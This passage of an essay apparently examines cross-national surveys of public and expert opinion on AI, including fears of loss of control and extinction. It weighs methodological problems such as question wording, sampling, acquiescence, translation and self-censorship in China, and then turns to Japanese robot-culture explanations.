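A few pollsters have asked about loss of control or extinction. Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam, for a 2026 poll reported by GZERO Media. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". This suggests that the fear of losing control is widespread, but the published results don't show whether it is more common in some countries than in others, because GZERO Media gives results by country only for whether people expect AI to make society better or worse.

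YouGov asked about extinction in August 2025, but only in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the US. Respondents picked the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The same countries differed much more in their general view of AI. In the four English-speaking countries, 25% to 28% of people thought its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain. If general pessimism about AI came mainly from fear of extinction, one might expect answers to the extinction question to vary more too.

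But the YouGov question measures how AI ranks against other disasters, so it's a weak test of either intuition. Someone who thinks AI could easily kill everyone would still leave it out if they thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change were more likely to do so first. Someone who doesn't believe anything on the list could end humanity might pick AI just to fill the three choices. The results do show that most people in all nine countries don't think of AI first when they think about the end of humanity.

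The closest thing to a comparison between China and the West comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of support for military uses of AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements about AI's risks and benefits, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), to show whether general attitudes to AI affect views of its military uses. One statement was "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." Another was that as AI takes over decision-making, "we risk losing control over our lives." The table gives the average answers, along with the average for four statements about benefits, such as economic growth and better planning by governments.

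| Country | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats | We risk losing control over our lives | Benefits of AI (four statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 5.60 | 5.34 | 4.37 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.11 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 4.69 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.00 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.25 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
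| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 4.45 |

All the averages for the existential statement are above 4, the midpoint. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic of the nine groups about AI's benefits, but on average they still leaned towards agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. Their average was 0.70 points below the Americans', a smaller gap than the 0.80 points between the French and the Italians. Within each country, individual answers typically varied by about 1.5 points around the average, so two Americans picked at random usually differ by more than the average American and the average Chinese respondent do.

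Chinese respondents differed more clearly from the rest on the statement about losing control. They scored 1.07 points below Americans and barely above the midpoint. But this statement isn't necessarily about superintelligence. A person could agree with it because an algorithm turned down her loan application. Finns were among the most inclined to see an existential threat, but they were much less worried about losing control over their lives.

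Taiwan is the most useful case for separating optimism about AI from beliefs about its dangers, because it ranked second only to China on benefits but was closer to the US than to China on both statements about danger. The Chinese and Taiwanese versions of the existential statement are almost word for word the same, in simplified and traditional characters, and both refer to a threat to human survival, so translation is unlikely to explain the 0.44-point gap between China and Taiwan. Translation may be why the German average is low, since the German version states that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, which is harder to agree with than the "could" of the other versions. Jungherr and colleagues checked whether their questions on military AI worked the same way in each country, but not whether these statements did.

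The existential statement is also mild. It says only that AI could pose a threat if its development goes unchecked, so people who trust their government to keep AI in check can agree without being worried. It doesn't mention machines smarter than people, and someone who agrees might be thinking of AI-controlled nuclear weapons. The averages are better evidence that people in China don't generally dismiss the danger than that people anywhere find it obvious.

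A more direct question can be hard to interpret too. The Swedish questionnaire in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asks whether AI development will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and anyone who says yes then chooses a date, from less than a year to more than 20 years away. The question asks for a forecast, so people can say no for different reasons. They may think that nobody will build such machines, that people will build them and keep them under control, or that the whole idea is ridiculous. Only the last of these is the implausibility intuition. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be terribly dangerous, and therefore expects governments to forbid it, would also say no.

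### Two Chinese surveys that seem to disagree

Two surveys carried out only in China asked about existential risk, and their results look contradictory. In the first, 68% of respondents saw such a risk, and in the second 17% did.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports on 1,032 valid questionnaires collected between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The questionnaire was shared through the messaging app WeChat and other channels, and nearly three in ten respondents were AI scholars or developers. It defined Strong AI to include both human-level AI and superintelligence. Of all respondents, 68.41% said Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans. Yet 77.13% said it should be developed, and about 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans.

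The two percentages add up to 145.5%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 45.5% of respondents thought both that Strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it. Respondents could skip questions, so the true figure may differ somewhat, but many of them clearly did not see the danger as a reason to stop. When asked to describe the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned that Strong AI might be impossible to control, and some wrote of machines enslaving or destroying humanity. The benefit they mentioned most often was higher productivity. Jungherr and colleagues found something similar in their nine countries, where people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses of it, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some respondents see dangerous technology as something their country should have.

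In April 2024, two researchers from Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a possible cause of human extinction. 80% thought that AI would do more good than harm.

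The samples and dates differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap between 68% and 17%. Zeng and Sun asked about a machine that, by definition, matches or surpasses people, so respondents only had to judge whether it would be dangerous if it existed, which is close to asking about the danger intuition. The students had to judge AI in general, and could disagree because they did not expect it to become powerful enough. About a third of them did not believe AI would ever be more intelligent than humans, and half thought it would. A student could, without contradiction, call the threat unlikely in the 2024 survey and agree that Strong AI poses an existential risk if asked Zeng and Sun's question.

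The researchers borrowed questions from American polls so that they could compare the results. In a YouGov poll, 44% of American adults thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely). The American research group Rethink Priorities got lower figures when it asked about extinction within a set period, such as 10 or 50 years. The 17% of students who agreed is well below YouGov's 44%, which is the best evidence here that the implausibility intuition may be more common among educated young Chinese than among Americans. But the students came from two elite universities and were asked whether they agreed with a statement, while YouGov asked adults of all ages how likely extinction was.

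In other comparisons, the students were no calmer about AI than Americans. Rethink Priorities' American respondents, like the students, ranked AI last among causes of extinction. On a question about worry in daily life, taken from the same American survey, 72% of Americans were worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. Another 31% of the students reported concern. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, surveillance received the most first-place votes and existential risk the second most. So the students thought AI was unlikely to end humanity, but many of them chose that possibility as the most concerning thing about AI.

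People can support strict control of AI without expecting it to kill anyone, so questions about policy are indirect evidence at best. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, describes a survey of 566 people in China about the letter. According to the student survey, 27.4% of those 566 people supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% a pause on all research into large models, but 90.81% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics and safety. A year later, 35% of the students supported a pause and 43% opposed one, but 85% wanted the government to regulate AI. In YouGov's poll, between 58% and 61% of Americans had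 supported a pause.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same combination in a larger and more recent survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US, conducted in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the US, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary policies, some of which put safety first and others innovation. The preference for safety was strong in Britain, Germany and the US, modest in India, and too weak in China to be statistically significant. The policies concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the results show a difference in priorities but don't directly measure views on superintelligence.

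None of these surveys gives a figure for Japan, South Korea or India on loss of control or extinction. For China, *Beyond Killer Robots* reports averages. It is the only survey here that put the same statements about danger to people in China and in Western countries, apart from the difference in the German version. Anyone who claims that Asians, or even just the Japanese, find AI takeover absurd is extrapolating from questions about products and society.

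### Chinese and other specialists

Specialists have thought more about the subject than the public, so their answers are less likely to be about chatbots. Among the 63 respondents in Zeng and Sun's survey who held honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations, 72.13% saw an existential risk in Strong AI and 79.03% wanted it developed, both slightly higher than among the other respondents. Their reasons for worry, which resemble those given by Yudkowsky and Carlsmith, included competition with humans for resources, machines that people cannot restrain, and the lack of any trustworthy guarantee. Among all respondents, however, people who worked in AI were less convinced of the risk than people in other fields.

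Most of these experts thought the machines they saw as dangerous were still far off. Asked which animal autonomous AI could match at most by 2030, 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat, and fewer than 5% humans. This may have made it easier for them to say both that such machines were an existential risk and that people should build them. Nobody has published a survey asking them the same questions since, and AI has advanced so quickly that their 2021 answers may be a poor guide to their present views.

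Zeng and Sun also concluded, on weak grounds, that Chinese scholars expect Strong AI later than their foreign colleagues do. They added up everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120", and got 89%, which is the share who expected Strong AI at some point. The most popular date was 2050. The student survey misreports the figure as 90% of respondents expecting Strong AI after 2120, which makes Chinese specialists look far more sceptical than they were. Zeng and Sun found little difference on whether Strong AI is possible. More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers they questioned thought it could be achieved, and they cite an earlier survey in which 75% of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US-based society, thought the same of superintelligence.

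Interviews with AI researchers also suggest a difference between countries. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and rapidly become more capable as a result. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism. A professor from China who raises the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network, said that people there "don't think it's possible", and that Chinese companies care about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money."

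But researchers from Germany and Britain expressed similar scepticism, and one doctoral student contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". If that is right, Silicon Valley is the exception and Chinese researchers are typical of those elsewhere. The interview study describes its international comparison as speculative, since it rests on a few people's impressions of their colleagues. Researchers who doubt a rapid intelligence explosion can still expect machines to overtake people over decades, with disastrous results.

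Some Chinese scientists have warned publicly about superintelligence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who ran the 2021 survey with Kang Sun, told a commentator from the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily why safety should be the top priority in developing it. They spoke after an open letter, supported by some AI pioneers, called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. China Daily published excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, adding that the views were not necessarily its own. We can't tell from one scientist's opinion how many of his colleagues share the intuition that AI is dangerous. But the article makes it hard to argue that the warning is a purely Western idea or that the Chinese state press treats it as absurd.

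### What each survey asked about

The table sorts the main surveys by subject. The right-hand column is the most relevant to the two intuitions, but it is empty for Ipsos, Gallup, Pew and GlobeScan, which supply most of the evidence that countries differ.

| Survey | Where | Products and daily life | Society | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025, in Stanford HAI | 30 countries | Nervousness and excitement about AI products | None | None |
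| Gallup, 2026, in Lau and Nugroho | 37 countries so far | Feelings about AI and trust in its answers | Whether AI will help or harm | None |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 37 countries, without China | Concern and excitement about AI in daily life | Jobs and inequality | None |
| GlobeScan, 2025 | 33 markets | None | How serious "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are, without saying which | None |
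| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025 | 7 countries, including China and India | None | Regulation at work, in policing and in war | None |
| Public First, 2026, in GZERO Media | 15 countries, including Japan and India | None | Whether AI will make society better or worse | Loss of control a common fear, with no country figures |
| YouGov, 2025 | 9 Western countries | Effects on everyday tasks | Jobs, democracy and news | AI as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction |
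| Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 | 9 countries, including China and Taiwan | None | Growth, jobs and elections | Losing control over our lives, and existential threats |
| *When Will AI Transform Society?* | Sweden | None | Whether AI will do all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligent machines that nobody can control |
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | China, many AI specialists | None | Benefits of Strong AI and whether to develop it | Existential risk from Strong AI |
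| Student survey, 2024 | Two universities in China | Worry in daily life | Good and harm, and regulation | AI as a threat to human existence, and its rank among causes of extinction |

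## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published findings about AI within a week of each other that seem to conflict. Pew found that Israel was the only one of its 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Gallup found positive feelings more common than negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) led with the Gallup result.

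Gallup's and Pew's results differ even for countries both covered, so their different selections of countries can't fully explain the difference. In Brazil, optimistic opinions outnumbered pessimistic ones in the Gallup poll, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a Mexican newspaper's account. In Pew's survey, 52% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, the same share as in the US, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary.

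### How Gallup and Pew reach opposite results

Gallup asks a yes-or-no question about each feeling. It counts anyone who reports curiosity, happiness or excitement as having positive feelings, even if they are also worried. Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, says in GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* that the prevailing emotions are "overwhelmingly positive", which is partly because Gallup counts curiosity as positive.

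Pew instead asks people to weigh their concern against their excitement and offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". Its question is also about the increased use of AI, so someone who is happy with today's chatbots could still be concerned.

Both pollsters could be right about the same people. Take an invented country of 100 adults:

| Adults | What they feel about AI | Gallup counts them as | Their answer to Pew |
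|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Enthusiastic, with no worries | Positive | Mainly excited |
| 34 | Curious or slightly excited, with no worries | Positive | Equally concerned and excited |
| 24 | Curious or excited, but also worried | Positive and negative | 20 mainly concerned, 4 equally |
| 17 | Worried, with no positive feelings | Negative | Mainly concerned |
| 11 | Nothing in particular | Neither | 3 equally, 8 no answer |

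The same population could produce a headline about worldwide optimism from Gallup's survey and one about worldwide concern from Pew's. Gallup would report that 72% had positive feelings about AI and 41% had negative ones, matching its actual averages across 37 countries. Pew would report that 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited, matching its actual medians, and that 14% were mainly excited, which is close to its actual figure.

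The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that people with mild positive feelings and no worries choose "equally concerned and excited", even though it isn't literally true of them. They might do so because the other answers are too strong, and Roser notes that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. The second is that most people with mixed feelings lean towards concern. American results give this some support. Pew Research Center (2026) found that between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the mainly concerned share rose from 38% to 52%, while the middle group shrank from 46% to 36% and the mainly excited group from 15% to 10%. Most of the growth in concern seems to have come from the middle group, so many people in it were probably already close to being mainly concerned.

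Gallup also asks about attitudes to AI only if respondents have heard of it, as Lau and Nugroho explain. In Malawi, Crónica reports, only 12% had. With a sample of about 1,000, Gallup's figures on Malawians' attitudes would rest on roughly 120 people, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with the 2.2 to 4.9 points that Gallup quotes for its national samples.

Pew asks its question of everyone, including people who have heard nothing about AI, and this probably accounts for much of the difference between rich and middle-income countries in its results. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones, but the share who had heard nothing about AI was 9% in the former and 28% in the latter. If none of the people who had heard nothing said they were mainly concerned, the concerned share among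 everyone else would be 44% (40 out of 91) in high-income countries and 43% (31 out of 72) in middle-income ones. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another, and its assumption is too strong because some people who had heard nothing about AI surely still said they were concerned. But since the nine-point gap could shrink to one point, it is not good evidence that people in poorer countries are less concerned about AI.

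Bangladesh's results are odd. By АПН's figures, it is one of five places in Pew's survey, with Ghana, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea, where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. But only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited, so even fewer were mainly concerned, and at least 80% chose the middle answer or gave none. In Gallup's poll, which left out people who hadn't heard of AI, Bangladeshis were among the least optimistic.

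The list of five also conflicts with Pew's statement that Israel is the only such country. Pew may have left out countries where the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, confirms that South Korea's gap is only three points, and with about 1,200 respondents per country, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 3.6 points. The Economics Observatory, however, counted South Korea as an exception alongside Israel when describing Pew's 2025 results.

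Accounts of the Gallup poll differ on whether the 93% for China refers to the country or to daily life. Both are right according to Crónica, which reports that Gallup asked both questions and that 93% in China answered each favourably. The answers differed slightly in Singapore, where 77% expected AI to help the country and 83% expected it to improve their own lives.

### Who answers the questions

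Ipsos warns that its online samples in China, India, Indonesia and 12 other countries are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. Its samples should be more representative in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online.

This probably makes the 15 countries look too optimistic. In about half of the countries in its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and Ipsos tends to miss these people. The effect may not be large, though. In Pew's South Korean sample, people who had heard a lot about AI were 20 points more likely to be mainly excited than those who had heard a little. If the share of well-informed people in an online sample were 30 points too high, and the same difference held, the sample would overstate excitement by about six points (30% of 20).

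Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, largely because poorer people more often say they are unsure. A sample of educated city-dwellers would therefore look too hopeful about AI in general but too gloomy about jobs. Across Ipsos's 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited (56%), so a sample with too many young people would overstate both.

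Surveys that use online panels anyone can join may also be unreliable. In an extreme American example from Roser, 20% of people under 30 in such a panel agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel. Some of the 20% were presumably clicking through without reading, and respondents who do that with statements about AI will seem to hold opinions they don't have.

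Pew Research Center recruits its samples more carefully, but it doesn't interview everyone the same way. For *How People Around the World View AI*, it interviewed people by telephone in some countries and face to face in others, while 4,842 of the 5,023 Americans asked how they feel about AI answered online. People often give more agreeable answers to a live interviewer than they do online, which may explain some of the difference between Americans and others.

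Unrepresentative samples alone can't explain Chinese optimism, because Gallup also found it in its World Poll, which is designed to represent each country's adults.

### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use the answers that a pollster offers. Some tend to agree with a statement whatever it says (acquiescence), and some tend to pick the middle of a scale (midpoint choice). *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese secondary-school students chose midpoints more often than Canadian and American students did, but the differences were small and rarely altered the comparison of average answers. Midpoint choice could still partly explain why 61% of South Koreans chose "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's survey, compared with 37% of Americans.

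The reference-group effect arises because people judge themselves against those around them, so the same person might rate himself as more relaxed in a nervous country than in a relaxed one. Cultural experts agree that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they put more weight on the group, but questionnaires in which people rated themselves failed to show this. In *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman, Peng and colleagues (2002) changed whom people compared themselves with, and the expected difference grew.

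The reference-group effect would usually hide differences between countries in views on AI, since people would rate themselves as about average for where they live. Differing standards can also reverse a ranking. King, Murray, Salomon and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people, which showed how each respondent was using the scale. After correcting for this, they found that Mexican respondents ranked higher, as one would expect, since Mexicans could vote their government out. Published polls on AI generally lack this kind of correction.

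Ipsos's results allow a rough check for acquiescence, because it asks people separately whether AI products and services make them excited and whether they make them nervous. Someone who agrees with everything will agree with both, so adding the two percentages gives an idea of how readily people in a country say yes, and subtracting one from the other cancels that readiness out. These are the figures for four countries in 2026:

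| Country | Excited | Nervous | Excited plus nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 142 | +16 |
| China | 83% | 40% | 123 | +43 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 97 | -31 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 78 | +16 |

The share of respondents who say AI excites them is 32 points higher in India than in Japan, and so is the share who say it makes them nervous. Excitement exceeds nervousness by 16 points in both countries. If Indian respondents simply agree with survey statements more readily than Japanese ones, the underlying attitudes could be identical.

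A general readiness to agree, or acquiescence, can't alone explain the gap between China and the US, because it would raise both answers. Chinese respondents were 50 points more likely to be excited and 24 points less likely to be nervous. The percentages for the two answers add up to 123 in China and 97 in the US. If that whole difference came from acquiescence, it would add 13 points to each Chinese answer. Without those points, Chinese respondents would be 37 points more likely to be excited and 37 points less likely to be nervous than Americans. The two gaps would still add up to 74 points, because the adjustment shrinks one by as much as it widens the other.

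The check has serious limits because a high sum can also mean that people have strong mixed feelings. Ipsos prefers this explanation, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the same people increasingly feel both excitement and nervousness. The two shares for India add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents must have agreed with both statements, but the sum doesn't show whether they meant both answers. A pollster could find out by adding a statement that contradicts both, such as "I have no feelings about AI", and counting how many of the same people agree with that too.

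Subtracting the percentages doesn't help either if a habit affects the two answers differently. People who avoid definite answers will shrink both percentages and the difference between them, so Japan's real balance might be larger than +16. If respondents think that enthusiasm is the proper answer, they will overstate their excitement and understate their nervousness, and both errors will exaggerate the difference.

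### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

Researchers who want to compare attitudes across countries test for *measurement invariance*, the property of a questionnaire that measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. The usual model treats the answer to each question as the sum of a starting point and the attitude multiplied by a weight:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + random error

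The weakest form of invariance requires that the same questions go together in each country, so that people who agree with one fearful statement tend to agree with the others. A stronger form requires equal weights, so that a given increase in fear raises the answer by the same amount everywhere. Comparing countries' averages also requires equal starting points, because otherwise two populations with the same attitude will give different answers.

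In the study by Jungherr and colleagues, the German version of the existential statement said "will" where the others said "could", which may have lowered German agreement. If the stronger verb lowered German answers by half a point, the German average of 5.03 would correspond to about 5.53 with the wording used elsewhere. That is almost the same as the Finnish average, although the published averages are half a point apart.

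Sindermann, Sha, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few tests of this kind on attitudes to AI, in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in Britain five statements, including that AI will destroy humankind. In all three samples the answers fell into two groups, acceptance and fear, in a similar pattern. This is some evidence for the weakest form of invariance, but it isn't enough to justify comparing averages. The averages would have been hard to compare anyway, because three-quarters of the German participants were women, compared with about a third of the Chinese participants.

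The fear scale combined the statement that AI will destroy humankind with "I fear artificial intelligence" and a prediction of many job losses. If answers to all three rise and fall together, some people who agree that AI will destroy humankind may be expressing a general dislike of AI more than a belief about extinction. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any single question on extinction, in any country.

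Most of the polls behind the country rankings can't be tested this way, because a test needs several questions about the same attitude and pollsters usually ask one. Gallup asks several, and Lau and Nugroho treat comparability as an open question. They plan to examine whether Gallup's definition of AI "produces comparable responses across diverse settings". The definition names different tools in different countries, so respondents in different countries may be judging different companies' products.

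### Translation

Several words in survey questions about AI are hard to translate, especially "excited". The nearest Spanish word, *excitado*, suggests sexual arousal, so translators have to use a word closer to "enthusiastic" or "moved". The German *aufgeregt* can mean either excited or nervous, so it doesn't work in a question that contrasts the two. "Nervous" in English ranges from mild unease before a speech to real anxiety, and few languages have a word with exactly the same range. Pollsters use both "risk" and "danger" about AI, but a risk can be something a sensible investor accepts, while a danger is something to avoid. Even "artificial" can mean "fake" in English, a sense that the Chinese *rengong* ("man-made") largely lacks.

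Finding out how many points each of these accounts for would take an experiment, such as one that randomly assigns the language in which bilingual people are asked the question. But translation can't explain all the differences between countries. English is the main language of schools and offices in Singapore, and many Singaporeans would be comfortable answering in it. Yet 77% of Singaporeans who knew of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36% of Americans.

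### Self-censorship in China

Some people in China may give the answer they think the authorities would like. Husan Chahal, a researcher quoted by Cave, says many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development and are eager for people to use it. A Chinese respondent might therefore feel that predicting harm from AI amounts to criticising the government.

Political scientists have measured this kind of concealment on other subjects with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which. The other half get the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has said so.

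Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments online in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Robinson and Tannenberg also found that wealthier, younger and urban people concealed their views the most. Ipsos's Chinese sample is tilted towards these groups, who would also be the least likely to answer frankly about AI if the same pattern holds there.

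AI is surely a less sensitive subject than the Communist Party, so 25 points is better treated as an upper limit. Subtracting 25 points from Gallup's 93% leaves 68%, about the same as in Israel (69%) and nearly twice the American figure. Chinese respondents also seem willing to express alarm about AI. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% saw an existential risk in Strong AI. Taiwanese people, who have no such reason to hide their views, rated AI's benefits almost as highly as mainland Chinese people did in the study by Jungherr and colleagues.

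### Which differences probably survive

The most reliable difference between countries is that people in China are more optimistic about AI in general than Americans are. If self-censorship had added 25 points to Chinese excitement in the Ipsos survey and taken 25 points off Chinese nervousness, the true figures would be 58% excited and 65% nervous, a balance of -7 instead of +43. Allowing another six points for a sample of educated city-dwellers would lower the balance to -13, which is still less negative than the American balance of -31. But most Chinese people would then be nervous about AI, so the order of the two countries is more certain than the popular description of China as a country that loves AI.

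American, British and Canadian worry also looks real, since it appears in polls with and without a middle answer. Optimism in Singapore and Israel is probably real too. Translation doesn't easily explain Singapore's optimism, and Israel was hopeful in Gallup's poll and more excited than concerned in Pew's. Vietnam's 91% is less certain because Vietnam is also a one-party state, though only a very large correction would bring it down to American levels.

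Many other differences are not reliable. Indians may seem more excited than Japanese people only because they agree more readily with survey statements. The lower concern Pew found in middle-income countries could come mostly from people who had never heard of AI. South Korea appears calm in Pew's survey because of a middle answer that may mean several things. Brazil's position depends on the pollster. For countries in the middle of any ranking, sampling, translation and habits of answering could plausibly cause errors larger than a difference of five or ten points.

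Few researchers have put the same statements about the danger of AI to people in China and the West. Sindermann and colleagues did, but their samples are too different for a comparison of averages, so the only usable comparison is in the study by Jungherr and colleagues. Americans' average agreement there was 5.59 with the statement about existential threats and 4.55 with the statements about benefits, a total of 10.14. The Chinese averages were 4.89 and 5.24, a total of 10.13. Because the totals are almost equal, there is no sign that Chinese respondents were readier than Americans to agree or disagree with everything, and the 0.70-point difference on existential threats probably reflects some difference of opinion. Self-censorship is a less likely cause here than it is for questions about benefits, since someone can say that *unchecked* AI could be a threat without implying that the government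 is failing to check it. But the difference is small and rests on one statement.

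## Japan's friendly robots as an explanation

The best-supported difference is between China and the United States, but writers who explain Asian optimism about AI by culture usually talk about Japan. They say that Japanese people grow up with comics about friendly robots and religions that see spirit in objects, while people in the West grow up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation since the early 2000s, mostly by asking people about robots or having them play games against machines. Some results support it, but far fewer than its popularity would suggest, and almost none concern machines smarter than people.

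### Astro Boy, Shinto and the Terminator

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) contrasts Japan's friendly robot heroes with a gloomier Western tradition. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, serialised from 1951 to 1981, a scientist builds a robot to replace his son and then rejects it. A second scientist guides the robot, who comes to fight crime and injustice. Doraemon, another popular character, is a robot cat who travels back from the twenty-second century to help a hapless schoolboy. In the West, Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, in a story about artificial workers who revolt. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has a similar plot, as do the Hollywood films *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

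The religious half of the account begins with Shinto, Japan's native religion. Shinto grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a stone or a tree can have a spirit, a robot presumably can too. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent soul, so they have less reason to think people possess something a machine must lack. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1982 that robots could realise their Buddha-nature. MacDorman and colleagues quote Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese robotics pioneer, who wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are its grandchildren. In the Bible, by contrast, God makes man in his own image and forbids idols, so someone who builds a machine in the image of man may seem to be taking God's place. MacDorman and colleagues also quote an Arab journalist who called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act".

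Frederik Schodt gave an early and influential version of this account in his book *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988). According to the blog New Savanna (2022), the book describes Shinto ceremonies that welcomed new robots to the assembly line. Scholars including Kaplan (2004), Kitano (2006) and Geraci (2006) have since cited Shinto animism or friendly media portrayals of robots to explain Japan's reputation.

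Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, brought the account to a wider audience in a 2018 essay for Wired, *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He also wonders whether the Western fear of robots comes partly from slave owners' fear that the people they oppressed would overthrow them, a fear he thinks may be almost uniquely Judeo-Christian. He says Japan had something that could be called slavery, but never on an industrial scale.

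Ito supports this with childhood memories, a remark by Tezuka that robots meet "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance" in Japan, and a late-1980s talk by a professor whose name he has forgotten. The professor showed a picture of a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was one of the team. Ito also calls Shinto the official national religion of Japan, although the constitution has separated religion from the state since 1947. He concedes that the West has friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the Jetsons' maid, Rosie.

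Most of Ito's examples are cartoon characters or factory machines, but he draws a conclusion about much more powerful robots. He writes that the Japanese have no fear of "our new robot overlords" and are "kind of looking forward to them". He is joking, but he also says that the people in the West who publicly fear that robots will rule humans are mostly powerful white men. He is therefore offering an explanation of why some people have the intuition that AI is dangerous.

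If the account is right, Japanese people should feel warmer towards robots than people in the West do. Those who know the stories best, or who hold the religious beliefs, should feel warmest. The difference should be much larger for robots and other machines that resemble living things than for technology in general.

### Surveys from the age of the robot dog

The early comparisons were made when Sony's robot dog, Aibo, was the best-known home robot. They are now dated, but they were the first to test the idea that Japanese people love robots.

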